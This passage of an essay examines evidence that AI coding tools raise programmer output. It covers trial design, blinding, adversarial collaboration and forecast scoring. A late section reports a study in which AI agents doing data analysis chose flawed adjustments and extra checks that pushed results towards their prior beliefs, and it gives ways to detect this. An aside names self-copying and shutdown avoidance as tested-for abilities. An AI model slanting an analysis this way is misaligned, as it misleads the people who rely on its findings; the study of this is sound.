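People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying their method to two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro or started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, also became much more active at first. The increase disappeared for GitHub Pro subscribers, but Docker users were still making 23% more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. Docker may have helped them, so 23% is a cautious upper estimate of this bias. It is much smaller than the 109% increase for AI agents working alongside developers, but it isn't negligible.

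Random assignment avoids both problems, because busy or enthusiastic people are no more likely than others to get the tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of its developers an assistant that suggested code. Across 4,867 developers, completed tasks rose by 26%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Microsoft sells such an assistant and had a reason to want a good result, but with random assignment it could not give the tool only to its best programmers.

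Demirer and colleagues estimated that autocomplete raised commits by 36%, which is within the range from these trials. This makes their comparison more believable for autocomplete, but the trials did not test agents.

The choice of average also affects the result. The 180% is an average of each developer's own percentage change, so a developer who rarely writes code counts as much as one who writes it all day. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise from 101 to 112, or 11%. (Demirer and colleagues give a similar example but put the combined rise at 5%, because they divide the average gain in commits by the combined total.) In their data, agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter and by 62% among the most active. An employer who wants to know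 how much more code a whole team will write needs the change in the total.

### What if people refuse to work without AI?

Random assignment works only if people accept their assignment. In METR's second experiment, some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of its benefit. The trials that Cui and colleagues analysed could give some people a new assistant, but researchers now have to take a familiar tool away from some participants.

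METR has considered several other designs, each with its own weaknesses.

| What researchers assign | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each task to AI or no AI | Compares each developer with themselves | Developers can hold back tasks they want AI for |
| Each person to AI or no AI | Nobody gains by holding back particular tasks | People who rely on AI may refuse to join, and the study needs many more people |
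| Fixed tasks, with or without AI | Developers can't choose which tasks to submit | The tasks may not resemble ordinary work, and people can still refuse |

The difference in the number of people needed can be large. Suppose that N developers each do m tasks, and that a researcher measures the logarithm of the time each task takes. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation between developers' averages, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between one developer's tasks. If half of the tasks or half of the people get AI, and it changes everyone's time by the same proportion, the standard errors of the estimated effect are

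$$SE_{\text{task}} = \frac{2\sigma_w}{\sqrt{Nm}}, \qquad SE_{\text{person}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{N}}.$$

Suppose 50 developers each do 16 tasks, with standard deviations of $\sigma_b = 0.5$ between developers and $\sigma_w = 0.8$ between tasks done by the same developer. The standard error of AI's estimated effect is about 0.06 if each task is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, and about 0.15 if each developer is. Assigning by task is more precise because differences between developers cancel out when each developer works both with and without AI. Assigning by developer would take about 360 developers to reach the same precision.

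For the doubling claim, assigning by person is still the better choice. A release combines many tasks, so researchers can't count releases with and without AI if every developer switches between the two. Developers may also have several agents working at once, making it hard to time any one task. METR suggests that trials in which people finish one task at a time may therefore understate AI's effect.

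Fixing the tasks in a trial makes it easier for the researchers' own wishes to influence the result. In the company's newer code, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44%, compared with an uncertain 12% in code begun before 2022. An enthusiast could therefore choose small, new projects for the trial, and a sceptic could choose a large, old one. Drawing the tasks at random from a list of work the company needs done would prevent this.

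Whatever the design, researchers can ask people to agree to work either with or without AI before learning which group they are in, and report how many refuse. They should also analyse anyone who later drops out, or secretly uses AI, as part of their original group. Otherwise the comparison would leave out the people who found it hardest to work without AI. Paying more and running shorter trials, which METR is considering, might persuade more people to take part.

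METR has also tried to estimate time savings without a trial. It took 5,305 records of seven employees' work with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and had another AI model estimate how long each successful piece of work would have taken an experienced engineer. The employees seemed to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. METR describes these figures as a rough upper limit on the gain in productivity, though an enthusiast might quote the 13 without that caveat.

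One reason is that people don't use the agent all day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, or 2.5 times as much. People also use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, which was true of about half of the eight pull requests that one employee examined. The AI model also tended to give longer estimates than the employees did, and METR had only 34 human estimates to compare them with. Such records are much cheaper than a trial, but they include no comparison with people who work without AI.

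### Hiding who used AI

Programmers know whether they are using AI, but a study can keep this from the people who judge their work. Otherwise, a judge who dislikes AI may notice more faults in code labelled as AI-assisted. Raj and colleagues found a similar effect in creative writing, where readers rated the same texts lower when they believed AI had been involved.

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. On average, the informed assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. A much larger study in 2020 compared trials with and without uninformed assessors and found no clear difference on average. That comparison is less direct, because the trials also differed in other ways. Keeping assessors uninformed is easy enough to be worth doing even if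 its usual effect is small.

Removing a label may not hide AI's involvement from judges. In Cun and colleagues' experiment, about nine in ten students recognised an unlabelled AI passage. AI tools also tend to title pull requests more uniformly than people do, so researchers can remove the titles before judges see the code. They can then ask the judges to guess which work involved AI. If the judges guess well, their ratings may still reflect their attitudes to AI.

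The same idea can help the analyst. One researcher who was surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) analysed a study's data and wrote up its results without knowing which experimental condition was which. A study of programmers could do this by calling the groups A and B until the analysis is complete. The analyst could still prefer a large difference, but would not know which choices made AI look better.

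### Who should analyse and describe the results?

Managers at the company that set the doubling target had an obvious reason to want good news. He and colleagues report that the company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or writing, and none of its employees was an author. This stopped the managers from choosing the analysis. The company was not typical, though, because it was keen on AI and put no limit on spending for AI tools. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. They have published their statistical code, but the data are private, so other researchers can't check how different analytical choices would have changed the results.

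Outsiders also have hopes about what a study will find. In the project that Borjas and Breznau analysed, teams of researchers reached different results from the same immigration data, although how far their politics explained this is in dispute. It therefore helps to publish the results of every reasonable method. One study estimated the average effect of adopting AI in several ways and found increases ranging from about 14% to 42%, one of which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Readers would be too confident if they saw only the 42%, and might think the study had found nothing if they saw only the insignificant result.

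The headline is the researchers' last chance to favour one side, and usually the only part most people read. They can write one for each possible result before they see the data, for example "AI doubled releases" if releases at least double and "AI raised releases, but did not double them" if the increase is smaller but clear. Some journals also offer registered reports, accepting a study for its methods before the researchers collect any data, so the researchers don't need a striking result to get published.

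### Designing a study with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what would count as evidence. In the programmer example, the sceptic would object to counting lines of code, and the enthusiast would object to allowing only two weeks to learn the tools. They could agree to count releases over a year instead. Each would also write down what they expected to happen and what they would conclude if it didn't.

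Isch and colleagues gathered the experiences of 29 researchers from 13 such projects. Most found them harder than ordinary research, largely because they had to agree on methods before they started. But serious conflict was rare, and most thought the result was better than their usual work. They recommended a detailed written plan and a neutral arbiter to settle disputes. They also advised including junior researchers, who tend to be less committed to an existing theory.

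About 34% of the researchers reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and the rest gave more complicated answers. None said that the results had favoured their opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had changed too little. This suggests that working with an opponent does not remove motivated reasoning, although many of the results partly supported both sides.

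The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one. People whose projects had collapsed would presumably have been less enthusiastic. The researchers also judged the quality of their own work, and hopes can influence that kind of judgement.

### Can opponents agree about AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project about the dangers of AI, not its benefits. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. The worried group were all experts in the subject, while the other group was made up of nine superforecasters and two experts.

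Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and discussed them online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the longer-term risk. The median unworried participant spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The two groups' views hardly converged. The unworried group's median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

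Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Both also saw a substantial chance of a very bad outcome, such as a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years (40% for the worried group and 30% for the unworried one). But they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the unworried group's was 2450.

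No question they found would settle much of the disagreement about AI's risk by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. AI's near-term economic effects did not seem central to the disagreement either, so learning that AI had doubled programmers' output would probably have changed few minds about the risk.

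A similar project about AI's benefits might go better, because participants could check some predictions by counting next year's software releases instead of waiting until 2100. But it might fail if they disagreed about what the benefits were for. The earlier project did not measure anyone's motives, so it can't show whether wishes kept the two groups from agreeing. The groups disagreed sharply about how quickly the world can change and how far to trust long theoretical arguments, which could be enough to explain the gap.

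### Scoring forecasts

People can also publish a probability before the result arrives and let someone score it afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone really believes that the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

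$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose an enthusiast gives an 80% probability that releases per developer will at least double in a coming trial, and a sceptic gives 20%. If releases rise by only 30%, the enthusiast scores 0.64 and the sceptic 0.04. One result doesn't show that the sceptic is a good judge of AI, but twenty such forecasts would be informative.

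Scoring predictions gives people a reason to state their beliefs honestly, but it may not make those beliefs less biased. In Mayraz's experiment with wheat prices, larger bonuses for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking. Scoring helps mainly by leaving a record that nobody can reinterpret later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from the institute's 2022 tournament with what happened. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters by more, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of existing trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

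A forecaster who predicts that AI will double programmers' output should have to be more accurate than a simple extension of the current trend. Readers should also be careful about trusting the same forecaster on distant questions, because in one forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views on long-term risks.

### When AI analyses the data

Researchers who hand the analysis to an AI agent to keep their own wishes out of it can introduce the agent's prior beliefs instead. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents artificial data on medicine, elections and military conflict. Within each subject, Yang kept the numbers the same and changed only what they supposedly described. Each agent analysed ten versions of the data under three descriptions per subject, with five attempts at each, for a total of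 1,800 runs.

Yang had first asked the agents which of several statements they thought more likely. For example, all four thought that alcohol was more likely than COVID-19 vaccination to cause throat cancer. Their later conclusions tended to follow these beliefs in all three subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, because in two of the subjects its yes-or-no answers barely changed when the description did.

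In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 invented health records and had to say whether an exposure, labelled as alcohol, vaccination or simply "X", caused throat cancer. In the main version, Yang built a real harmful effect into the records. An agent could find it by adjusting for differences that existed before the exposure, such as age and earlier illnesses. But if the agent also adjusted for doctor's visits or medicines recorded afterwards, its estimate missed some of the harm, because the exposure could have affected those too.

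Yang also ran a version in which the exposure was harmless but the same mistaken adjustment made it look dangerous. The table shows how often each agent settled on an analysis with the mistaken adjustment.

| Agent | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccine | No harm, alcohol | No harm, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
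| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often for vaccines when it hid harm and more often for alcohol when it created harm, which in both cases moved the result towards what they already believed. Claude showed the pattern only when the harm was real. After finding the correct result, all four agents also ran more commands if it showed that vaccines were harmful, as though looking for a reason to reject it. The evidence of selective analysis was weaker for elections and military conflict.

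Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, defined as favouring a conclusion that one's prior supports. This definition doesn't require the agents to want anything. An honest analyst unsure which adjustment was right might also treat a surprising result as a sign of a mistake. But the agents had little reason to be unsure, because the data description stated that the visits and medicines came from the follow-up period.

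An agent that uses its prior beliefs honestly can still mislead the person who asked for the analysis. Someone who already doubts that vaccines cause cancer might count the agent's conclusion as new evidence, even though it partly reflects the same doubt.

Clearer instructions helped, but only partly. Yang tested this with GLM-5.2 alone, using the data with a real harmful effect. With the original instructions, the model found harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs, a gap of 88 percentage points, even though the numbers were identical. When Yang specified that the aim was to estimate the total effect of the exposure, the gap fell to 72 points. When the instructions also made clear that the visits and medicines came after the exposure, it fell to 54.

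An agent could make the same mistake with programmers' data. AI makes pull requests larger, so an agent that adjusted for their size would remove part of AI's effect on output. He and colleagues left size out of their main comparison for this reason. A researcher who uses an agent can specify such choices in advance and replace "AI" and "no AI" with neutral names. Running the analysis again with the names swapped would also help, since the agent should then reach the opposite conclusion. The researcher can also check the agent's commands for analyses it tried and dropped.

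### A checklist for the doubling claim

- Define "output" before looking at any results. Releases per developer would be a better choice than lines of code.
- State what would count as doubling, by when, and what result would show that the claim is false.
- Ask what the figure compares. At the company, 2.09 compared two periods, while 1.46 also allowed for changes among colleagues.
- Count the people who refused to work without AI, and find out which tasks they held back.
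- Remove signs of AI use before anyone judges the quality of the code.
- Publish the results of every reasonable analysis, including the least favourable one.
- Have someone who hopes for the opposite result agree to the plan and the possible headlines.
- If an AI agent analyses the data, swap the labels and check that its conclusion changes with them.
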